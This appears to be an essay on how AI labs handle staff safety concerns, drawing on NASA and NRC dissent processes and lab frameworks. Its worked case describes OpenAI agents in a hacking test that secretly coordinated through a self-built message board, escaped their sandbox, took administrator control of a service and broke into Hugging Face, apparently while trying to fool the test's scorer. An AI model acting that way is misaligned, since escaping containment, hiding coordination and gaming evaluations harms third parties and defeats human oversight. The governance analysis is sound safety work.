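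In February 2026, Anthropic again let the team read the redacted passages, this time for a report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) received a draft of the team's review while preparing its own. Anthropic says the team had access in April to the redacted text of the risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, although access doesn't guarantee a written critique. Outside review also seems to have had some effect. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February Risk Report about automated AI research and wrote an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

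Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, included a review by a copy of the company's model Mythos 5. Anthropic gave the model access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily concealed anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The model disclosed that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and called the section candid and largely faithful. It also made three criticisms, which Anthropic published, including that one passage was "more reassuring than the full record".

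A reviewer that can read that much in under half an hour could greatly reduce the work of examination, and it has no financial stake in the result. But Anthropic trained it, and the report assesses whether models like it can be trusted. So it makes more sense to use it to find passages for people to check than to make it the examiner.

### The case for internal audit

Schuett proposes that AI labs adopt internal audit, which banks and most listed companies already have. In the usual arrangement, the teams that build and sell products manage the risks they create, and specialists in areas such as compliance and security advise and challenge them. Internal audit checks whether this arrangement works. It reports directly to the board, usually through the audit committee, rather than to the executives it examines.

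The argument for an internal audit function is that most directors are part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. An executive might report that the risk from a model is low, and the head of audit could tell the board that the method behind that estimate is flawed. Auditors could also sit in on discussions of test results, challenge convenient interpretations, look for dangers that nobody tested for, and check whether staff follow the safety framework in substance or only complete its formal steps.

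Schuett also suggested that internal audit could receive reports from whistleblowers. Staff might trust internal auditors more than they trust other departments because management doesn't control them. The auditors are still part of the company, so staff could show them material that would be dangerous to circulate outside. He acknowledged that auditors don't typically do this.

Schuett's article describes several drawbacks of internal audit. Audits annoy busy people and could delay a release by weeks or months. Executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Very few people know both auditing and AI, so labs would have to train auditors in AI and AI governance specialists in auditing. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this evidence comes from ordinary companies, where auditors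 work with established standards. No equally established standards exist for testing whether a model can help make a weapon.

An auditor would therefore be better at establishing that the engineer's colleagues had three days and outdated tools than at judging how much this mattered. The finding would still be useful, because a board that learned it three weeks before a release could ask for a technical panel, and would know that the finding came from neither a disgruntled tester nor a defensive manager.

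When Schuett wrote, none of the frontier developers appeared to have an internal audit function. Anthropic's stock market listing doesn't necessarily change this, since Nasdaq, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, doesn't require listed companies to have one. A lab could also set up an audit team that examines only its accounts. Schuett mentions a worry from the auditing literature that an organisation's reputation can depend more on being seen to be audited than on whether the audit has any substance.

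### How the US nuclear regulator examines disagreements

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, has dealt with technical disagreements among its own staff for decades. An NRC engineer who thinks the agency has made a mistake about safety can file a Differing Professional Opinion.

1. She discusses the problem informally with her supervisor. If the agency is still drafting the document she objects to, she can refuse to concur and attach her reasons, under a separate procedure.
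2. If the agency has already taken a position, she describes it in writing, explains how her view differs and sets out what could happen if the agency doesn't adopt it.
3. After an initial screening, a senior official, usually the head of the office responsible for the subject, appoints a panel, normally of three people who weren't involved in the disputed decision. She can propose candidates for one of the seats.
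4. The panel agrees with her on a summary of the issues, studies the documents, interviews people and reports its conclusions and recommendations.
5. The official who appointed the panel decides what to do and sends her the decision and the reasons for it in writing.
6. If she disagrees, she can appeal to the agency's most senior staff official, the Executive Director for Operations.

The agreed summary takes little effort, and it helps prevent an examiner who misunderstands a concern, or prefers an easier one, from carefully answering the wrong question. An AI lab could adopt this step right away. The panel can also examine the substance of the disagreement, which OpenAI's reviewers may not have to do. The weakest part of the process is that the official who chooses the panel and makes the decision often runs the office whose position is in dispute.

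Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the process in July 2013. Geologists had discovered a fault close to the plant, and he argued that it and two other faults could shake the reactors harder than their licence allowed. He thought the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the plant met the licence. The panel disagreed, mainly because engineers had already analysed the plant for stronger shaking from a different fault. The official responsible agreed with the panel in May 2014, and the Executive Director rejected Peck's appeal that September.

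Peck lost, but people who hadn't made the original decision answered his actual argument, and the NRC published the file. The process took 14 months, during which the plant kept running. If an AI lab took that long, an engineer who objected to a release would get an answer more than a year after it.

People who file these opinions seem to win outright fairly seldom. A win rate would be hard to interpret, because a panel can reject the main claim and still recommend improvements, and because the easier disagreements get settled before anyone files. Fear of reprisal is a clearer problem. The NRC's own study, completed in 2018, found that some people who had formally disagreed with the agency believed they had suffered for it, for example through worse appraisals or exclusion from work. These are perceptions, and the people who felt mistreated had more reason to respond. But they arose at an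 agency with a written policy against retaliation, civil service protections and no product to launch, so a lab shouldn't assume that a well-designed panel will make its staff feel safe.

### The missing pictures of Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA engineers saw the impact on film the next day but couldn't tell how much damage it had done. Over the following days, engineers tried three routes to get pictures from military telescopes and satellites that might have been able to photograph the wing in orbit.

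The head of the group that analysed launch film made one request for pictures of the shuttle, and a manager at the contractor that ran shuttle operations started another. The third came from Rodney Rocha, a leader of the team assessing the damage, who emailed his engineering managers to ask whether NASA could beg for outside help. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, tried to find out who had a formal requirement for the pictures. She didn't ask the damage assessment team. The people she did ask didn't know of a requirement, and she had the request to the military cancelled.

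The team then learned that it would have to show a mandatory need for pictures. It couldn't do so without knowing how bad the damage was, and it needed the pictures to find out. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible, but never sent it to his managers. His team instead used a computer model whose test data came from pieces of foam hundreds of times smaller than the piece that hit the shuttle. The managers heard the team's reassuring conclusion without much of the uncertainty. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

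The accident investigators found that managers had reversed the usual burden of proof, so that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe when managers should have had to prove it was safe. The managers also had a stake in the answer. NASA had accepted foam strikes on earlier flights, and finding this one dangerous would have called those decisions into question and threatened the launch schedule. The safety staff, who might have intervened, depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding and mostly stayed quiet.

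A review of the kind OpenAI describes might have helped here, because the decision makers didn't have enough information and hadn't consulted the right people. But it would have had to happen within days. The investigators thought a rescue by another shuttle would have been very risky but possible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority, with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule, to set technical requirements and decide on any exceptions. NASA eventually adopted a version of this. Engineers, safety specialists and medical staff with "technical authority" now report through a separate chain from the project managers, even when they work on the same project every day. So the people checking a decision can know the hardware well without depending on the project manager for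 their budget.

NASA also set up a formal dissent process. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, disagree but support it, or ask for a formal dissent. For a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint document containing the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and their recommendations. It goes to the next level of management and the matching level of technical authority, and if the dispute continues, it can go as far as NASA's Administrator. If there isn't time to write the document first, the two sides can present the disagreement together in person and do the paperwork afterwards. The engineer could use the joint document to separate what everyone accepts about the tests from what they dispute.

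In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again come off its tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station until they were rescued. The two officials put their objections in writing but didn't appeal, because they agreed that the crew could shelter there. Discovery flew in July and landed safely, though that doesn't settle who was right about the foam. Griffin relied on a fallback that the dissenters had examined and accepted. An AI lab that overrules its biologists because other safeguards will catch any misuse should likewise be able to show that the biologists, or someone equally qualified, have tested those safeguards.

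## Giving a concern force in the decision

Suppose biologists from another team rerun the tests with better tools and find that the model helps a would-be weapon maker far more than the first results suggested. The examiner reports that the engineer was right. The lab could still release the model on the planned date. The finding might go to someone who can only pass it on, or arrive after the company has announced the launch. The chief executive might fully accept the finding but decide that a rival's release matters more. Or everyone might agree that the safeguards need work but lack the computing power to do it.

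A lab can make this less likely by deciding in advance how a sound concern will affect a release. Every way of doing so has a drawback for leaders, because it must be able to stop them from doing something they want to do.

### Stop authority

Stop authority is the power to halt a test, training run or release until someone has answered a concern. Without it, the work continues while people argue, so each day of argument helps whoever wants to proceed.

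Toyota's factories are the usual model. A worker who sees a defect pulls a cord, a team leader comes over, and the line stops only if they can't fix the problem before the car leaves the work station. Most pulls cause almost no disruption, so workers can act on a suspicion. A lab could copy this by letting anyone on a testing team hold a release for 48 hours, and letting only someone more senior extend the hold.

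OpenAI's "Control Room" system can cut off further model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. But an engineer who doubts a test has no published right to trigger such an order.

Halting work on a model is expensive. IT之家 reported that a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet in September 2026, and that OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. How long a delay is justified depends on the danger. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A two-week delay that cost $400 million (an invented figure) would be worthwhile if it had more than a 1 in 500 chance of preventing $200 billion in damage.

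A well-founded worry about biological weapons might easily meet that standard, but most worries wouldn't. If a lab granted 50 two-week holds a year and ran them one after another, each year's holds would take almost two years. So a short hold should be easy to get, and a long one should require an examiner's support.

Leaders who dislike stop authority can weaken it without abolishing it. They can give it to someone whose promotion depends on the head of the launch. Even a brave person in that role may feel that each use of the authority uses up goodwill, and save it for a worse case. Leaders can also call a launch a "limited preview" or internal use, which may not count as a release.

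### Thresholds fixed in advance

A threshold commits a lab to act if a model turns out to have a certain ability, and the lab makes that commitment before anyone knows how inconvenient acting will be. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the features that labs' frameworks share include commitments to stop deployment if dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready. With such a threshold, the engineer only has to show that the model may have crossed it, and doesn't have to persuade anyone that the risk matters.

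OpenAI tested this in 2026 with a model called Astra. Its framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, roughly the ability to break into many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra had reached it, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

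"Cannot rule out" is a useful standard because it makes doubt about the tests a reason for caution. The engineer's complaint is that the tests are too weak to rule anything out. Anthropic used the same standard in May 2025, when it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 although it had not established that the model needed them.

Still, OpenAI didn't quite do what its framework seemed to require. Under the April 2025 text, the company should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in mid-August, when Astra may already have reached it, the company was still planning the update, and some Astra training and testing continued under new security requirements.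 OpenAI could reply that those requirements were the missing safeguards. The threshold seems to have influenced the company heavily, helped by the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI's leaders still decided what crossing it meant.

Thresholds also cause false alarms, since other protections can make a model safe enough even if it crosses one. They are also easy to blur. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" as well as test scores to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Using judgment is sensible when the tests are poor, but it also lets people reach the conclusion they wanted.

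A lab can also change its safety rules. In May 2025, about a week before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its stronger security standard had to protect the model from. OpenAI had revised its release rule a month earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Experts disagreed about the new version. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards.

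OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must first conclude that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Labs need to revise thresholds as they learn, but they could avoid most of the suspicion by applying a looser threshold only to models they haven't started testing.

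### The burden of proof and the Challenger launch

When a lab can't settle a dispute before the release, the side with the burden of proof loses. Suppose staff raise 20 concerns, 10 of them sound, and examiners can settle only eight in time, four of each kind. That leaves six sound and six unsound concerns undecided. If staff have to prove danger, the lab acts on four of the 10 sound concerns and none of the unsound ones. If management has to prove safety, the lab acts on all 10 sound concerns and six unsound ones.

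The gap between those shares (*s* − *u*, from the central test) is 0.4 in both cases, so moving the burden doesn't make the lab any better at telling sound concerns from unsound ones. It replaces six missed dangers with six needless delays, which is well worth it when the concern is about biological weapons but not when it is about a minor product feature.

NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol misplaced the burden of proof on 27 January 1986, the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and rubber stiffens in the cold. The forecast for the launch was around freezing. The coldest earlier launch, at 53°F (12°C), had produced the worst leak of hot gas past the seals.

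On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers, including Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, advised against launching below 53°F. NASA managers objected, and one of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol asked for a break, during which a senior executive told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation without giving the engineers a vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

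Boisjoly later told the presidential commission that the engineers had been expected to prove beyond doubt that launching was unsafe, the reverse of a normal flight review. They couldn't, because the seals had also leaked on a warm day and nobody had flight data from anywhere near freezing. Under the normal burden of proof, that lack of data would have stopped the launch, because nobody could have shown that the seals would work.

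The engineers had better evidence than they presented. Their charts left out the flights without seal damage. Across all 24 flights, seals had suffered heat damage on all four of the coldest and on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include the four coldest would have been about 1 in 300. But the engineers had put their case together in a few hours, and a reversed burden of proof tends to fall on the people who have had the least time to prepare.

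In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that after years of flights with slight seal damage, everyone, including the engineers, had come to see the damage as acceptable, so managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. If she is right, the burden of proof matters even more, because a lab that has released ten models without a disaster will probably feel comfortable releasing the eleventh.

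Several industries deal with this by requiring a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation before continuing training runs would move the burden in this direction. However, it treats full safety cases as an aspiration, and its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

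OpenAI's new security rules already work this way for some research. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, on the time needed to meet them: "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads".

Nobody can prove that a new kind of model is safe, so requiring proof would block every such launch. Labs will therefore settle for "safe enough", and the people who want to launch will usually write the safety case, which argues that the model meets that standard. The engineer could find her own team's weak tests cited there as evidence that the model is harmless. Someone outside the launch team needs the right to reject the safety case.

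### Written answers before sign-off

The senior NASA officials who gave final approval for the Challenger launch never learned that Thiokol's engineers had objected. A lab can prevent this by attaching unresolved dissent to the document the decision-maker signs and requiring a written answer before the signature.

This takes executives a few hours at most. The company's lawyers may mind more, because proof that the chief executive read a warning and went ahead could badly hurt the company in court. But that risk also helps, because someone who has to sign an answer will probably read the objection more carefully.

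A busy manager can defeat the rule by condensing six pages about poor tools and lost time into "some testers would have liked to do more", so the engineer should approve any summary of her objection. Leaders can also make the decision in conversation and have someone write up the reasons later. To prevent this, the answer should be dated, and the release system should block the release until the dated answer is recorded.

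### Deadlines tied to the release

A deadline has force only if missing it delays the release. Otherwise managers can win by answering slowly.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 shows how a fixed launch date can limit the time for safety testing. The Washington Post reported that testers had about a week to check the model for catastrophic risks, and that the company had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The tests may well have reached the right answer, but it seems unlikely that a tester with a serious doubt that week would have been given another month to investigate, even if she needed it.

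A binding deadline lets one person delay a release by objecting on the last day. To prevent this, a lab could set a cut-off a week before the release, and after that delay the launch only for concerns based on new evidence. But managers could then avoid objections by circulating the test results late or bringing the release forward. So the time for objections should start when staff can see the results, and an earlier release date shouldn't shorten it.

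### Computing power and the Superalignment promise

Even a team with excellent access to leadership can't do much if it has to ask someone else for computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI set up Superalignment, a team for controlling future AI systems whose members included Leopold Aschenbrenner. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a cofounder, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the work over four years.

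OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" in 2023, which was a fixed amount at a company that was growing very fast. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, that amount would be under 7% of the total by mid-2024 and about 2% a year later. It also wasn't clear how much of it the team should get in any one year.

In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computing power and had never come close to providing 20%. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that people who had worked on or with the team put its actual share at 1% to 2%, much of it on old chips.

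Leike resigned that May. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied, agreeing that OpenAI had much more to do. The company dissolved the team within days.

Few safety researchers have had more standing than Leike and Sutskever, and OpenAI's promise to their team was public. They still had to ask for the resources, and the people they asked had products to launch. Leike did have an obvious interest in getting more chips, as every research team at a lab does, and OpenAI could have pointed out that the four years had barely begun.

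OpenAI now gives some safety work more dependable resources. It estimates that its new monitoring of models uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Because OpenAI requires monitoring for the riskiest training and tests, the computing power for it grows automatically as the models do, and the monitoring team doesn't have to argue for it each quarter. OpenAI has also moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems ahead of other research.

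Research is harder to tie to a training run than monitoring is. But a lab could at least reserve enough computing power to rerun disputed tests and let the examiner control it. Some chips would sit idle, and other researchers would resent it. Managers could also keep the promise in name only by supplying the slowest machines or counting ordinary product work as safety work.

### Who can stop what at three labs

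The labs' frameworks give formal decision rights to different people. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, but the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May refers to the Preparedness Framework's appendix for details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions.

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (RSP 3.4, July 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a release | The chief executive or a designee, advised by the SAG | The RSO; the RSO and chief executive approve Risk Reports | A corporate governance body that reviews the safety case |
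| Who can overrule them | The board | The board | Executives at Google and Alphabet |
| Must the decision-makers see staff dissent? | No | Yes, when staff comment on a draft Risk Report | The framework has no such rule |
| Who can change the thresholds | The chief executive, after a SAG recommendation | The board, after consulting the Trust | Google |

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can recommend but not block, and leadership may accept whatever risk remains. On paper, the board's power is broader than the Safety and Security Committee's (SSC) power to delay a release, because the board can reverse any decision under the framework and order a different course.

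Directors can use that power only if they know there is something to reverse. In OpenAI's first framework, which *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* analysed in 2023, the SAG sent its reports to leadership and the board at the same time. The 2025 version instead gives the SSC "visibility into processes" and lets it ask for reports, but the committee is unlikely to ask if it doesn't know about a disagreement.

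Employees can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with exceptions for very sensitive information. This could help the engineer a good deal by showing her whether the SAG knew how little time the testers had. She can also raise a concern through Compliance, but nothing in the framework ensures that the SAG or the chief executive sees it before the decision. Leadership can also change the threshold itself through the process it uses for everything else.

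Anthropic's leaders have less freedom to rewrite the rules alone, because the board has had to approve changes since the first version in 2023. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can't normally halt a release. Its ability to elect directors is a strong power, but too slow to affect a release three weeks away. Since April 2026 it can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewer, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). The staff comments that reach the chief executive and RSO with a draft Risk Report are the closest thing to mandatory dissent at any of the three labs, although the two executives don't have to answer them.

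Google DeepMind's framework requires an adequate safety case before the general release of a model that has reached one of its "critical capability levels". This puts the burden of proof on those who want to release the model. But the framework doesn't make any named person responsible for hearing dissent, so an outsider can't tell whether an objection from staff would reach the body that decides.

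### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Earlier versions of the RSP committed Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that as a general commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts many of the strictest safeguards in the second group. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades its progress, as AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* describes. According to TIME, the company would still delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

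Anthropic gave several reasons. The state of the science of testing made its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Probably no single company could provide some of the security it had promised for future models. It had hoped governments would turn the labs' voluntary rules into law, but they hadn't. And if a careful lab paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development. Jared Kaplan, then the Responsible Scaling Officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

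Chris Painter of METR told TIME that the change suggested Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He liked the emphasis on openness, but worried that without firm thresholds the danger could rise gradually without any one moment setting off an alarm.

That worry applies to staff concerns. Under the old policy, an employee who showed that a model had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards could point to a promise to stop. Now her evidence is mostly one factor in weighing risks against benefits. In its first Risk Report under the new policy, Anthropic judged the risks to be low and concluded that continuing passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because it kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. A company could claim that benefit for almost any release. The employee then has to show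 that the risk outweighs it, which moves some of the burden of proof back onto her.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, and the old promise was weaker than it looked because the company could adjust the standard a week before it applied. The new policy also requires Anthropic to regularly publish an argument for why it should continue at all, which the old one didn't. But the new policy probably makes it harder for a sound concern to stop a model.

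It did create one new veto. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the Trust must both approve a decision to proceed that rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger Anthropic's models add to that already posed by rivals' models. Executives therefore can't use the most tempting excuse for overruling staff without that approval. But they can avoid the vote by concluding that the risk is low in absolute terms, in which case the decision depends on tests like the engineer's.

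## Worked case: the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, and meant to keep them off the internet. Hundreds of agents found a way to exchange messages and got online anyway. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had concluded that the agents were mostly looking for a way to fool the test's automated scorer.

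OpenAI didn't know about the break-in for about a week. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved, and it said so publicly the next day.

Some of OpenAI's staff had noticed problems weeks or months earlier. One team saw agents reach the internet, but the leaders who later handled the problem didn't have all the information. Separately, two employees told top executives that test monitoring was too weak, but the executives prioritized the release schedule.

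### What staff saw from May to July

The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August. In May, the agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. The notes grew into a kind of message board, and by 26 May the agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed instances of internet access that OpenAI didn't allow. OpenAI didn't say which team this was, whom it told, or whether anyone tried to cut off the access.

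On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board and moving through the network via the service behind it. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. They apparently didn't discover that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service the day before.

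The agents used the service so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. On 5 July responders opened a security incident, found the takeover and took the service offline. They closed the flaws they knew about, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board and didn't see why it mattered that the agents were communicating.

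On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service and set up a new message board. On 11 July, they began extracting data from Hugging Face's systems.

These signals should most clearly have changed the decision to resume testing. The leaders knew that agents had broken into a service, so they had it repaired. That would have been a reasonable response to an isolated flaw, but the agents had been sharing their discoveries for nearly two months, and agents that do this will probably find the next flaw too. The people in charge on 5 July didn't know about the board, although the 27 June responders had known about it for eight days.

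The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* put it more harshly, saying the company "knew in late May" that its models were getting out. One team knew, but whether the company did depends on whether anyone who could stop the tests had heard about it, and OpenAI's account suggests that no one had.

That account is hard to check. According to Forlini, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their analysis doesn't cover what staff saw before then. OpenAI's version is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company, but outsiders can't rule out that its leaders understood the message board and carried on regardless, which would look worse.

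### What two employees told executives

The other warning became public in September 2026, in a New York Times story by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, which DT Next republished. Months before the attack, two employees had e-mailed top executives that they were worried OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. The reporters saw messages from the exchange, but the story doesn't quote or date the e-mails.

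Two employees also told the reporters that staff had been raising concerns about the tests for months. Others had asked about vulnerabilities in the software the company used for managing day-to-day safety. Each time, they said, managers dismissed the questions or acted too slowly.

At least one outsider had a similar experience. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private chats. He said the report stalled in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted friends at the company and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey. They responded well and OpenAI fixed the flaw, but most people who find a problem don't have friends at the company.

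OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to safety, took reports seriously and had internal channels for raising safety issues. He said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some development. In the comments the Times printed, he did not dispute the exchange or explain the executives' answer. His point about internal channels is a weak reply, because the two employees had already taken their warnings to the company's top executives.

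The story calls for caution because the employees spoke anonymously and the Times, as it disclosed, is suing OpenAI over copyright. The executives may also have given reasons that the story leaves out. But OpenAI's own report supports the substance of the two employees' complaint, at least on monitoring. Before July, the company monitored models' written reasoning mainly in internal coding, rather than in research work such as these tests.

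### Where each warning got stuck

The six stages that a concern has to pass show how little the two failures had in common.

| Stage | What staff saw, May to July | The two employees' e-mails |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | Yes, more than six weeks before the attack | Yes, months before the attack |
| Someone raises it | Unclear in May; a security tool raised the alert in June | Yes, in writing |
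| It reaches someone obliged to answer | The message board was unknown to the leaders handling the July incident | It reached top executives, who replied |
| Someone examines it on its merits | Partly: responders traced the June alert but apparently missed the takeover | No sign that anyone did |
| Someone with authority decides | OpenAI resumed the tests while its response leaders lacked part of the picture | The executives kept to the schedule |
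| The lab acts in time | No: the July repairs held for about two days | No: the monitoring came after the attack |

The handling of the May observation failed two of the criteria for a working pathway. The observation apparently didn't reach anyone who had to answer it, and no shared record connected it to the June alert or the July incident. Fixing this would take little effort. Anyone who saw an agent cross a boundary could enter it in a single log, with a named person required to respond to each entry and whoever approves the restart of a test required to read the log first. On 7 July, the approver would have found both earlier episodes there. Better protection from retaliation probably wouldn't have helped, since nothing suggests that the team was afraid to speak.

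The problem on 27 June was a judgment about what to do with incomplete facts. The responders had established that agents were doing something nobody had intended, but the test continued. Pausing the test by default until someone understood the activity would have given them time to find the takeover.

A log or a better hotline would have made almost no difference to how the e-mails were handled. There is no sign that anyone without a stake in the release date checked the monitoring. The answer that the tests must go ahead quickly was not an adequate reason, because it would fit almost any complaint. OpenAI's policy also gives staff no appeal to the board's safety committee.

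Under a stronger process, an independent reviewer would have examined the monitoring within days, and the next test could not have started until the executives answered the findings in writing. They might still have kept to the schedule, but one of them would have had to sign a document accepting that OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability without properly monitoring them.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the executives had agreed to similar monitoring in the spring, staff might have stopped the attack. This is uncertain because OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what to look for, and an earlier version would probably have been cruder. An alert also helps only if the people who receive it stop the test, which they didn't do on 27 June.

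### How much of this is hindsight

Readers of the timeline know which signals mattered, but the staff didn't know at the time. So it helps to ask how specific the warnings were and how often similar ones came to nothing.

The May observation was specific and required no prediction, because agents had already reached the internet against the rules. But it gave little hint that they would attack another company. The June alert was more ambiguous than it looks today. The agents were taking a hacking test, so responders would have expected activity that resembled hacking and may have thought the test was working normally. However, the responders had also found agents cooperating through a channel that nobody had given them, which the test didn't call for.

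The e-mails were apparently the least specific, since they were about monitoring in general. That seems a weak objection, because someone who complains that nobody is monitoring the models can hardly be expected to list what monitoring would have found.

OpenAI hasn't published how many alerts like the one on 27 June were false alarms, so outsiders can't tell whether the on-call staff made an unusual mistake or a routine decision that usually turned out fine. The best clue is in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, according to which OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* noted that this is the company's own count of incidents, not of confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI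 may have discovered many of these incidents only when it looked back after July.

If agents often crossed boundaries and nothing terrible happened, staff may have stopped finding it alarming, much as NASA grew used to slight damage to the shuttle's seals. That would make the June decision easier to understand, but it would also mean the lab had a larger problem than one bad decision.

To illustrate how many false alarms a lab should tolerate, suppose that holding one test for a day costs $1 million and an incident like this costs the lab $400 million in paused work (both figures are invented). If a hold reliably prevents the incident, holding saves money on average as long as more than one alert in 400 would otherwise lead to an incident, even before counting the harm to anyone else. So the lab could accept hundreds of false alarms for each real one. It couldn't halt all its research for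 every alarm, but on 27 June it only had to decide whether to hold a single test.

The excuse that the danger was clear only in hindsight is even weaker for the failure to pass information on, because nobody had to foresee an attack on Hugging Face to write a two-line note about agents getting online.

It's much harder to say whether acting earlier would have prevented the attack. OpenAI did act on 5 July, and agents were back on the internet about two days after it rebuilt the service. A quick repair in May might only have delayed them, but it might also have changed what they learned. The research model that led the attack was trained while the board and the internet access were available, and its agents worked out how to build a new board on 8 July.

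OpenAI concluded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web went further in its headline, claiming that the signals could have prevented the breach, which the evidence doesn't establish.

### What OpenAI changed in escalation and monitoring

OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing, and aims to cover all work in which a model has access to tools. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. Staff have 30 minutes to prove such an alert false, and they can end the experiment. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

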